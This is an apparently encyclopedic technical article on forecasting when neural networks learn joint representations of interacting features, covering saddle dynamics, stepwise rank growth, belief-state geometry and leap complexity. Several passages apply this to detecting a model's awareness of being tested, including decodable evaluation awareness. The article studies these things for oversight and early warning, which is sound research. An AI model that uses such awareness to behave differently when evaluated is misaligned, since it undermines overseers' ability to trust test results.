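# Predicting when neural networks learn to represent interacting features during training

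## What is being predicted: features that interact and the dimensions they need

Predicting when a neural network will learn to represent interacting features means identifying in advance the point in training when its internal activity begins to carry information about how two or more features combine, beyond what it carries about each one alone. This is a problem in the theory of how networks learn, and it also matters for AI safety because some combinations concern a model's own circumstances, such as whether it is talking to another machine and whether someone is testing it. Networks often learn structure in steps separated by pauses, and in simple cases theorists can calculate when the next step will occur. It is unclear how far these calculations apply to combined features in language models, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as learning a combined feature.

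### Training, activations and directions

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. In next-token training, a program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, would affect the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each such shift is a training step. The network receives no labels for who wrote the text or why. If its weights come to encode such things, it is because doing so helps predict tokens.

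For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, these activations are held in what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the residual stream. Each token starts as a vector, every layer adds another vector to it, and a final matrix converts the sum into next-token probabilities. If the residual stream has width 120, its value for each token is a point in a 120-dimensional space. In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction in that space.

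Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and multiplies it by a strength called the singular value. The matrix's rank is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, which is the number of independent directions the matrix uses. Random starting weights give nearly every matrix full rank, with many tiny singular values, so experimenters often look at the activations instead. They find the directions along which the activations vary most and count how many are needed to account for most of the variance, usually 95%. This count is called the effective dimension.

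A network with two weights, u and v, can illustrate a saddle point. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and should learn to multiply it by some positive number s. Its loss is ½(s − uv)². The saddle point is at u = v = 0, where the slope is zero for both weights but raising both together lowers the loss. Gradient descent that started exactly there would never leave. If it starts nearby, with very small weights, the loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops quickly.

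Larger networks have many saddle points. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes training from very small weights as moving from one saddle to the next until the network fits the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that two-layer linear networks, the clearest case, learn the components with the largest singular values first. The network must escape a saddle to learn each component, and the rank of the solution increases as it learns more of them. This pattern, called stepwise learning, depends on the initialisation scale, which is the typical size of the weights before training.

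### Factors, and beliefs about them

What a new direction might represent depends on the process that produces the data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who joins midway and receives a 1 cannot tell whether it was the fixed 1 or the random digit. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer should put probability 2/3 on a random digit coming next and 1/3 on a 0. If the next digit is also a 1, the observer can tell that the first was the fixed 1 and the second was the random digit, because only that sequence gives two 1s in a row.

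The process has three hidden states, and the observer's belief assigns a probability to each. The three probabilities sum to one, so two of them determine the third, and the belief needs only two dimensions. In general, a belief over d states needs d − 1 dimensions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on a different three-state process and found a plane within its 64-dimensional residual stream on which the positions of the activations almost exactly matched the correct beliefs. In this literature, "belief" means only a probability distribution that a researcher can recover from activations.

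Most text has several hidden parts, or factors, such as who is speaking and what the setting is, each with its own state. Activations can encode beliefs about these factors in two natural ways. A factored representation encodes a separate belief about each factor in its own subspace. A joint representation encodes a belief about every combination of factor states, so it includes any correlations between factors.

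If N factors have d states each, separate beliefs about each factor take N(d − 1) dimensions, while a joint belief over all d^N combinations takes d^N − 1. For five three-state factors, that is 10 dimensions for separate beliefs and 242 for a joint belief. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares these two figures in its experiments. With ten such factors, separate beliefs would need 20 dimensions and a joint belief 59,048.

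The 242 directions can be grouped by how many factors they involve. The number of directions that involve exactly k factors is the number of ways to choose k factors out of N, times (d − 1)^k. With five three-state factors, 10 directions involve a single factor, 40 involve two, 80 involve three, 80 involve four, and 32 involve all five. A network might learn the directions for one pair of factors long before those for any other pair, so anyone forecasting "joint representation" has to specify which combination of factors they mean.

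Whether the lower-dimensional, factored representation loses information depends on whether the factors are conditionally independent. Suppose that for each token x, a matrix T(x) lists the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. If η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after x is ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues call the factors conditionally independent when T(x) is a tensor product, T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ …, with one matrix per factor (⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next). An observer can then update each factor's belief separately, so a joint belief that starts as a product of separate beliefs stays a product, and the factored representation loses nothing. Otherwise the factors are dependent, and beliefs about them stay correlated even after the observer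 has taken the text into account.

Factors may influence one another heavily and still be conditionally independent. In a conversation, for example, speaker A's words change what speaker B does next, but an observer who has the whole transcript can follow each speaker separately. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that act on each other in a loop, provided that the beliefs about them start out uncorrelated. Hiding one agent's actions from the observer can destroy this independence. In one process analysed in the paper, the correct belief needed 8 dimensions when everything was visible and about 22 when one agent's actions were hidden.

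Two features interact when their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. If f is some output and each feature is 0 or 1, they interact when f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is not zero. A network can produce an interaction from a factored representation, since a later layer can multiply two separately stored probabilities. However, no later layer can recover a correlation from the separate probabilities alone if they do not contain it.

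### Two factors and one noisy token

The smallest case that shows what is lost has two factors, A and B, each fixed at 0 or 1. Before any token arrives, all four combinations are equally likely. A single token then gives a value for each factor. With probability 0.8 the token is correct. Otherwise it is picked at random from all four possible tokens, so it may still be correct. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues passed their training data through a larger version of this noisy channel.

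Suppose that the token is (1,1). If the true state is (1,1), the chance of receiving that token was 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85. In each of the other three states only a random draw could have produced it, and the chance was 0.2/4 = 0.05. Because the four states began as equally likely and these numbers already sum to one, they are the new belief. Adding up the rows where A is 1 gives 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9, and the same holds for B. Here is the belief beside the one that an observer would rebuild by multiplying the two separate probabilities:

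| State (A, B) | Correct joint belief | Product of separate beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.85 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| (1,0) | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| (0,1) | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| (0,0) | 0.05 | 0.01 | +0.04 |

The covariance between the factors is 0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.04. The information lost is the sum of each correct probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the rebuilt one, which is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.81) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.09) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01), or about 0.063 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is the mutual information between A and B, and it is the least that any factored belief could lose by this measure, since the product of the separate probabilities is the closest product to the joint distribution. The increase in next-token loss may well be smaller, because it depends on how much later tokens depend on the correlation.

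Although 0.063 nats is small, it can matter when the observer learns more. Suppose the observer learns that A is 0. Under the correct belief, the token must have been noise, so the probability that B is 1 falls to 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The factored belief has no link between A and B, so that probability stays at 0.9.

Or suppose that a second token comes through the same channel and reads (0,0). The correct belief is now about 0.47 on (1,1), 0.47 on (0,0) and 0.03 on each of the mixed states. Each factor taken alone is back at one half, exactly where it began, so a factored representation would be the same as if no token had arrived, although A and B now agree with probability 0.94. The loss has grown to about 0.48 nats. An observer who kept only the two separate beliefs after the first token, and updated from those, would do worse still, and end up with 0.78 for each factor instead of 0.5. (A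 transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and need not make this second mistake.)

The joint belief needs a third dimension because the two halves of the token fail together. If each half were correct with probability 0.9 independently of the other, the separate beliefs after (1,1) would still be 0.9 and 0.9, but the joint belief would be their product, and two dimensions would be enough to represent it. The extra direction is the pattern of signs in the last column, (+1, −1, −1, +1), which is also the pattern in the test for an interaction. With two binary factors, the gap between a joint belief and the product of its separate beliefs always lies along this direction. In larger systems, the direction of the gap varies with the belief.

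Now suppose A is "the speaker is an AI" and B is "this is a test". The token becomes a cue in the prompt, such as a line that looks like the header of an automated evaluation, which is usually genuine but sometimes stray text. A model that reads the header and then learns that the speaker is human should doubt that it is in a test. A joint representation lets it do so, whereas a model with only separate beliefs would still treat a test as 90% likely unless it recomputed the probability from the text. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in and its ability to act on that knowledge, consists largely of facts that depend on each other in this way. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the essay that preceded the 2024 paper of the same name, listed situational awareness among the capabilities to study in toy models.

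The relabelled example also shows how easily a measurement can miss an interaction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a direction that separates prompts announcing "a real user" from prompts announcing "an AI evaluator". This contrast changes A and B together, so it compares state (0,0) with state (1,1). The interaction component, which would distinguish a joint belief from two separate ones, has the same sign in both states, so it cancels when they are compared.

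### Room, representation and use

"The network now combines A and B" could describe three different events, which may lie far apart in training.

The network may have room for the joint belief, meaning that its residual stream is wide enough and its activations vary along enough directions. A network needs this room to represent the joint belief, but having it is only weak evidence that the network does so. In the five-factor experiments, it already took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the untrained network's activations, and those dimensions held no learned beliefs.

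The activations may instead represent the joint belief. In the two-factor case, this means that a researcher can recover the covariance between A and B from the activations, beyond what the separate beliefs explain, on texts not used to fit the readout. A regression with enough inputs can find patterns in noise, so this test needs controls. In the 2024 experiments, Shai and colleagues shuffled which belief belonged to which text and confirmed that the geometry disappeared. They also found a process whose beliefs were represented well by all the layers together but not by any single layer, so probing only one layer would have missed them.

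Effective dimension is an uncertain guide to this event. It can be high when the network represents no belief, as in the untrained network, and it can stay low when the network represents the joint belief. Suppose that a network encodes the two separate beliefs and, on the same scale, the leftover covariance from the one-token example. Over the four possible tokens, the covariance direction accounts for only about 2% of the variance, so the effective dimension at the 95% cut-off is 2, the same as for a factored representation, even though the activations contain the whole joint belief. Ehrlich and colleagues add that measures based on variance cannot count features in superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

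Finally, the network's behaviour may depend on the joint belief. Decoding alone cannot show this, and intervening is a better test. Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded one agent's state with the belief from a different text, and the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. The beliefs they replaced were factored, and some of the processes they tried responded less well, but the same method would also work for a covariance direction.

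There is decent evidence that a network can represent something before its behaviour shows it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained an image generator on large red, large blue and small red shapes, then asked it for small blue ones. They could reliably get small blue shapes from about training step 6,000 by adding the right vectors to the model's activations. Ordinary prompts worked from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in the others. The images were simple and the two features were independent by design, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about language models. A similar gap does appear in language models, though. Heidari and colleagues could decode from six of them whether a prompt came from an evaluation, while at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of it.

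Of these events, the representation of the joint belief is the right target for a forecast of when features combine. Behaviour is also a legitimate target, and often the one that matters for safety, but it needs a separate forecast because a joint belief may be present in the activations for thousands of steps before ordinary prompts reveal it, or may never affect what the model does. The point at which the network gains room for the belief should not be the target. The theory of stepwise learning applies most directly to that event because it concerns when a network gains a direction, but a new direction may have nothing to do with A and B.

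A forecast of any target needs an onset, which is the first training step at which a stated measure passes a threshold fixed in advance. For A and B, the measure might be how well a held-out regression recovers their covariance. The lead time is the interval between making the forecast and the onset. When an ability depends on the joint belief, the joint representation is a precursor of that ability, meaning an internal structure that the ability needs and that forms earlier. The precursor's onset can then serve as a warning.

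## Calculating when gradient descent adds a new direction

For the simplest networks, an exact formula gives the time when training adds a new direction. Most later work covers more realistic networks, but its results are less exact.

### One direction in a linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a linear network with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, and gradient descent adjusts both to reduce the squared error. Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn is then determined by the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. Each singular value s of that matrix, together with its input and output directions, is called a mode of strength s. If the starting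 weights line up with the modes, each mode evolves independently, like the two-weight network that illustrated a saddle point in the previous section.

Let a and b now stand for those two weights, and let u = ab be their product, which is the strength the network has learned so far. Gradient descent with small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. It follows that a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab)/τ, so the difference between them never changes. Weights that start out equal therefore stay equal, and their product obeys

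τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, but from such a small base that the output hardly changes. As u approaches s, the growth stops. Integrating from a starting value u₀ gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength:

t½ = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

The table applies this to three modes. All times are in units of τ, and u₀ is 0.0001 except in the last column.

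| Strength s | 10% of final strength | 50% | 90% | 50%, if u₀ is 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| 0.1 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 80.6 |

If the learning rate is 0.0005 and each step uses the whole training set, τ is 2,000 steps. The three modes reach half strength at about steps 9,200, 17,000 and 69,000.

If we count a mode once it reaches half strength, the rank of the network's overall map is 0 until 4.6τ, 1 until 8.5τ, 2 until 34.5τ and 3 from then on. The starting size u₀ determines whether learning looks like a staircase. A mode of strength s takes about 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of that strength regardless of u₀, but the wait before the rise grows with ln(1/u₀). When u₀ is 0.0001, the mode of strength 0.5 reaches 10% only 0.6τ after the strongest mode reaches 90%, so there is almost no plateau between the two rises.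 With the smaller u₀, the gap is 5.2τ and the plateau is clear.

The loss is a poor indicator of whether the network has learned the weakest mode. An unlearned mode of strength s adds ½s² to the loss, so at the start the mode of strength 1 accounts for 79% of the loss, the mode of strength 0.5 for 20%, and the mode of strength 0.1 for less than 1%. The weakest mode takes the longest to learn, and learning it reduces the loss the least.

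A forecaster in the middle of the run needs to know the strength, s, of the structure that the network has not yet learned and the current size of the direction that will represent it. At 10τ, for example, the weakest mode has grown from 0.0001 to 0.00073. Its contribution to the loss has fallen by only 1.5%, but putting 0.00073 into the formula in place of u₀ correctly predicts that the mode will reach half strength after another 24.5τ. Halving s changes the prediction much more than halving u₀. Using half the true value of u₀ makes the predicted time 3.5τ too late, while using 0.05 for s instead of 0.1 moves it from 34.5τ to 62τ.

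The calculation needs the current size of each weight, because their product u doesn't determine how long learning takes. If a starts at 1 and b at 0.0001, u still starts at 0.0001, but a mode of strength 1 reaches half strength after about 0.6τ instead of 4.6τ, because only one weight has to grow.

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 input patterns whose output features came from a branching tree, a simple model of categories and subcategories. They started from small random weights, which were not aligned with the modes, so the modes competed and the network learned them later than the formula predicted. They still judged the formula a reasonable approximation for this network and for one with a tanh nonlinearity (a smooth S-shaped function at each hidden unit), though they expected the tanh result to depend on the problem.

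### Which direction comes next

When directions affect one another, a theorist has to work out which direction comes next before calculating when it will be added. A procedure called greedy low-rank learning can determine the order. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, credit Zhiyuan Li, Yuping Luo and Kaifeng Lyu with showing in 2020 that gradient descent from small weights is equivalent to this procedure when the task is to fit a matrix as a product of several others. The procedure starts from the best fit of rank zero, which outputs nothing. It then moves in the most promising direction, improves the fit as far as rank one allows, and goes on to rank two only if some error remains. This gives the order in which directions are added and a rule for stopping, but not the times at which gradient descent adds them.

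Boix-Adserà and colleagues calculated when gradient descent adds each new direction for a class of networks that includes a simplified transformer. A transformer's attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head has four weight matrices that act through two products: the key–query product determines which tokens the head reads from, and the value–output product determines what it writes. In the simplified version, all four matrices are diagonal, so each weight acts on only one coordinate. The output then depends on the attention weights only through products of pairs of weights, uᵢvᵢ, although the rest of the network may be nonlinear.

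The argument for the linear network also applies here. For each pair, uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant. Near a saddle point the gradient barely changes, so each pair grows exponentially at a rate gᵢ, which is how fast the loss falls as the product uᵢvᵢ increases. If gᵢ is negative, the pair grows at rate |gᵢ| and its product becomes negative. A pair that starts at size α therefore takes a time of about log(1/α)/|gᵢ| to reach size one. For α = 0.01 and gᵢ = 1 this is 4.6, as in the table, where weights of 0.01 give a u₀ of 0.0001.

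The algorithm calculates this time for every coordinate and activates the one with the shortest time. The active coordinates then settle at a new stationary point, which takes almost no time compared with the plateau. The algorithm then recalculates every gᵢ at the new point and repeats the process, with the inactive coordinates keeping their growth so far.

The recalculation can change a predicted activation time substantially. Suppose that α is 0.01 and two coordinates have rates of 1 and 0.5. The faster one activates at time 4.6, when the slower one has grown to 0.1, halfway to size one on a logarithmic scale. If the slower one's rate is still 0.5, it activates at 9.2. If learning the faster coordinate has cut that rate to 0.25, it activates at 13.8, and if learning has raised the rate to 1, it activates at 6.9. Such changes in rate are likely when features interact, because what a network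 has learned about A can change how much it gains by learning about A and B together. An activation time calculated at the start of training may therefore need to be revised until the earlier steps are over.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that training follows this schedule as α shrinks towards zero. Each stage takes time proportional to log(1/α) and adds at most one rank to one of the two products in a single head. The proof requires that no two coordinates tie, that each stationary point is a strict minimum for the coordinates already active, and that slight noise does not change where those coordinates settle.

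The loss can also drop suddenly at a stage where the network gains no rank. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, calculated every saddle and every jump time for linear networks with diagonal weights, in the limit of vanishing initialisation. In their two-coordinate example, the network moves from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to the solution, (−0.2, 2). The middle jump turns one coordinate on and the other off, so the loss drops while the number of active coordinates stays at one. The network cannot go straight from (0.2, 0) to the solution because the first coordinate has to change sign, which it can do only by returning to zero and staying there through another plateau.

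Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested whether rank also grows in ordinary transformers by training vision transformers on the image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and GPT-2, an early language model, on the Wikitext-103 text collection. They trained all layers with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Ordinary starting weights already have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change in the two attention products since the start of training. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Three equal singular values give a stable rank of 3, and one large value with several tiny ones gives slightly more than 1. The stable rank of the change rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. In the vision transformers, smaller starting weights made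 this pattern clearer.

This broadly fits the theory, but almost any process that learns many things at different speeds would produce the same result. The runs were also far from the conditions the proof assumes. They used full matrices, which have no fixed list of coordinates to choose from, and Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Their cross-entropy loss, the kind used in next-token training, may let weights grow without limit, and then the stationary points that the proof relies on would not exist. The experiments are decent evidence that the rank of what a transformer has learned increases during training, but they do not test whether anyone could have predicted when an increase would happen.

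### Why training passes through simpler networks

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general reason for the steps. On their account, a solution is simple if a narrow network could express it, and width is the number of units in a layer. What this means depends on the architecture:

| Architecture | Unit | A simpler solution has |
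|---|---|---|
| Linear network | hidden neuron | lower rank |
| ReLU network (neurons output zero for negative input and leave positive input unchanged) | hidden neuron | fewer kinks in its input–output function |
| Convolutional network (small filters slide across an image) | filter, or kernel | fewer distinct kernels |
| Attention network | attention head | fewer active heads |

Each step adds exactly one rank only in the linear case. A newly active attention head can write to several directions at once, so a forecast that the effective dimension will rise by exactly one at each step may be wrong even when the theory holds.

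The account starts from points where a narrow network's gradient is zero. Adding a hidden neuron with all its weights at zero doesn't change the function the network computes, and for common architectures the gradient stays zero. The best solution for a narrow network is therefore also a zero-gradient point of every wider one, usually a saddle point, because the wider network has some way to do better. There are also paths between these points. Two ReLU neurons with proportional weights have proportional gradients, so they stay proportional throughout training and are equivalent to one neuron. Gradient descent therefore keeps a network with many such pairs effectively narrower than its number of neurons suggests.

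Real starting weights do not satisfy these conditions exactly. A network stays close to one of the simple paths only while one direction, or one unit, grows much faster than the others. Zhang and colleagues found that this difference in growth comes from the data in linear networks and from the starting weights in attention.

In a linear network, a direction of strength sₖ grows like e^(sₖt). If all directions start at a small size ε, then by the time the strongest, with strength s₁, reaches size 1, another has reached about ε^(1 − sₖ/s₁). For ε = 0.01, a direction half as strong as the strongest has reached 0.1. A direction 90% as strong has reached 0.63, so the network will learn it at roughly the same time as the strongest.

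Zhang and colleagues analysed linear attention, a simplified form of attention in which each head multiplies its key weights by its query weights, so a head's growth rate depends on its size. The simplest equation with this property is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). A unit that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at t = 99, when a unit that started at 0.009 has reached only 0.08. Even if the units are equally useful for the task, a 10% difference in their random starting values decides which one the network uses first.

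Simulations supported this distinction. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths in the data equal, linear networks kept only their initial plateau, whereas the plateaus in linear attention became shorter but did not disappear. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in linear attention, because the largest of many random starting values lie closer together. Adding neurons to linear networks made little difference. The quantity to measure before a forecast therefore depends on the architecture, and a forecast for attention needs to account for the starting values as well as the data.

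*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the time of each jump that covers both kinds of growth in two-layer networks. A neuron is dormant while its effect on the output is negligible. Its utility is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error, calculated with the neuron's weights rescaled to length one. The neuron becomes active when its utility, added up over time, reaches a threshold that depends on its starting size. When utility is quadratic in the weights, as in linear networks, the threshold is the natural logarithm of one over the starting size, or 4.6 for a starting size of 0.01. When utility is cubic, as for neurons that square their input, the threshold is one over the starting size, minus one, or 99 for the same starting size.

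Kunin and colleagues applied this to networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. The task is relevant here because neither number alone provides any information about the answer. The networks build the answer from waves of different frequencies, called Fourier features, and the formula correctly predicted that they learn these in order of decreasing size. The formula has been proven to match gradient descent only for diagonal linear networks, in the limit of small starting weights.

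Zhang and colleagues' results on stopping points and simple paths hold for deep networks, but their analysis of growth covers only two layers, and they conjecture that it extends to deeper networks. Their account can also fail in shallow networks. A tanh network begins by growing one direction, much as a linear network does, but proportional tanh neurons do not stay proportional, so nothing guides the network to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues also do not generally expect steps when the starting weights are large and random.

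Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed similar steps in a one-layer transformer with standard attention. They generated sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of unequal importance. At first, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. One head then moved to the next group while the others compensated, and by the end each head attended to a different group. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally important, the network learned one group, determined by chance, and then the other two together, in two steps instead of three. When they initialized the heads identically, the network never progressed beyond the first pattern. With less training data, the network completed fewer stages, so a step the theory predicts next may never happen.

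In this task, each group adds its own term to the score of every possible next token, so the transformer had to learn three separate contributions and no interaction between them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the order in which separate features are learned, but it provides no evidence about joint features. Yüksel and colleagues' proof covers a simplified regression version of the task.

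### Leaving the first saddle in a deep network

Depth can greatly lengthen a plateau. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) derived how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth nonlinearities and a single output. They found that its length depends much more on the number of layers that start small, which they call r, than on the total number of layers.

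A chain of single weights shows why. Suppose r of them start at the same small size ε and the rest are of ordinary size. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other small weights, so a small weight w grows at a rate proportional to w^(r − 1). This is the exponential growth of the two-weight network when r = 2, but with more small weights the growth is far slower at first and then explosive. The table gives the time the small weights take to reach 0.1, in units set by the signal strength and the size of the other weights.

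| Number of small layers, r | Starting from 0.01 | Starting from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese proved that deep nonlinear networks follow the same pattern, with a time roughly constant for r = 1, proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to 1/ε^(r − 2) for r > 2. In each case the time is also inversely proportional to the signal strength, Γ. One can calculate Γ without training the network by multiplying each input vector by its target value, averaging over the data, and taking the length of the result.

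Their theorem leaves a constant of proportionality open, which they set by measuring one escape on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then used that constant to predict escape times for several other targets and starting sizes, and for CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison of 18 conditions, predictions based on Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions that added up the strengths of the individual features were off by 49%, because features can partly cancel one another. Of all these results, this one comes closest to successfully predicting when a change will happen during training.

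The formula does not extend to a pure interaction. Let A and B each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the target be their product. This is the same pattern of signs that separates a joint belief from two separate beliefs. The target is uncorrelated with both A and B, so Γ is zero and the formula gives no time. Rawal and DeWeese say that any escape must then come from higher-order effects, on a different timescale. Other theorists measure the extra difficulty with leap complexity. If the target also has parts that depend on A or B alone, Γ is positive, but the formula predicts only when the network learns those parts, not when it learns the product.

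Rawal and DeWeese also found that the network learns all the features with a linear signal together as it leaves the first saddle. It grows along one direction, which represents a weighted sum of the features, with fixed weights and no interaction between them. Because several features appear at once, an observer might mistake this sum for a joint representation.

ReLU networks need separate treatment because the theory of Rawal and DeWeese requires smoothness, and a ReLU has a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that on the fastest escape from the first saddle, the weight matrices of later layers are close to rank one, and the deeper the layer, the closer they are. Early layers can gain more than one direction, as in the paper's example of eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with targets that alternate between +1 and −1. For a three-layer network,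 the best rank-one escape has a speed of 0.414, but an escape with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to find the faster one. In a six-layer network trained on MNIST, the loss plateaued twice. Each layer had one large singular value after the first plateau and a second by the end of training.

For deep nonlinear networks, both of these theories cover only the first escape. The ReLU paper only conjectures that later saddles follow the same pattern. Rawal and DeWeese explain that they cannot restart their calculation at the next saddle, because by then some directions in the weights have grown and others may still be tiny. The first escape also matters least for forecasting joint representation, since a network will usually have learned something about A and about B before it learns how they are related.

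### Order, scaling and dates

The order of learning is the easiest of these predictions to make but the least useful for planning, because it doesn't show how long each step will take. The linear network learns its three modes in order of strength whatever their common starting size, u₀, but the wait between the last two is 26τ when u₀ is 0.0001 and 63τ when u₀ is 0.00000001.

A scaling law describes how the wait changes when another quantity changes. For example, reducing the starting weights tenfold might lengthen the plateau by a fixed amount. Such laws usually omit the constant, and even with the right constant they are exact only in a limit that real networks do not reach. For a mode of strength s = 0.1 and starting weights of α = 0.01, the limiting formula log(1/α)/s gives 46τ, but the exact time to reach half strength is 34.5τ. At starting weights of one millionth, the error is still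 9%.

The predicted training step also depends on the learning rate, which is part of τ. In the linear example at 10τ, the weakest mode has 24.5τ to go, or 49,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005. If the engineers then halve the learning rate, as many training schedules do, the remaining time doubles to 98,000 steps. No single τ applies to a whole network trained with Adam, because Adam scales the steps for different weights differently.

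The forecaster also has to know which direction to measure while it is still tiny. In a linear network, this direction can be calculated from the data, because the correlations between inputs and outputs determine every mode before training starts. In a language model, the direction that will encode the covariance between A and B depends on how the network has already represented each of them.

Calibration can replace some of this knowledge. Rawal and DeWeese needed only one measured escape to determine their missing constant, and it held for networks of the same design trained on other data. But these were all first escapes. A language model would probably learn a joint representation at a later step, after earlier learning has changed the growth rates, so a constant measured at the first step may not apply.

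## How much longer combinations of features take to learn

The formula for linear networks can't predict how long a pure interaction takes to learn. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the target y = x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with both, so a linear network can't learn it.

The linear theory would still work if the product x₁x₂ were itself an input, because Zhang and colleagues state their linear results for any fixed transformation of the data. The network would then learn the product like any other direction of strength 1. But someone would have to know which product to add, and 100 inputs contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four.

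Whether a combination is hard to learn depends on how the input encodes it. Suppose a single token gives the values of both A and B, and the network has one input coordinate for each of the four possible tokens. The product of the two values is then a weighted sum of these coordinates, with weights +1, −1, −1 and +1, so a linear network can learn it. If the two values come from separate words in a long text, the network has to learn which words to combine, and the linear theory doesn't predict how long that takes.

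### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed estimating how learning time grows from a property of the target called the leap. They consider targets that depend on only a few of d inputs, and the network isn't told which ones. When the inputs are +1 or −1, any such target is a sum of products of distinct inputs, each with its own coefficient. If the products with non-zero coefficients are put in some order, each product introduces some number of inputs that did not appear in the earlier ones. The largest of these numbers depends on the order, and the leap is the smallest value it can take.

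The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term introduces one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3, because it introduces all three inputs at once. With Gaussian inputs, powers of an input also count toward the leap. For example, x³ − 3x depends on a single input but has leap 3, because it is uncorrelated with both x and x².

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary fully connected network learns a target of leap L in about d^max(L−1, 1) steps of online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a fresh example at every step. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total computing time is about d^max(L, 2). The conjecture assumes squared error and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

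| Target | Leap | Steps | Total time | Steps at d = 100 | Total time at d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | d² | 100 | 10⁴ |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | d | d² | 100 | 10⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | d³ | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | d⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

These figures suggest that an interaction between only two features need not take much longer to learn than the features themselves. Severe delays begin when a network has to find three or more inputs at once. The figures are too rough to use as predictions of training time, because they leave out constants that could easily be 10 or 1,000.

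### Why simpler terms shorten the wait

The powers of d come from how the weights grow. Suppose a neuron must learn a product of k inputs, and its weight w on each input starts at about 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d is 100. The gradient for each weight contains the product of the other k − 1 weights, so each grows at a rate proportional to w^(k−1), much as the weights of a deep network do near its first saddle.

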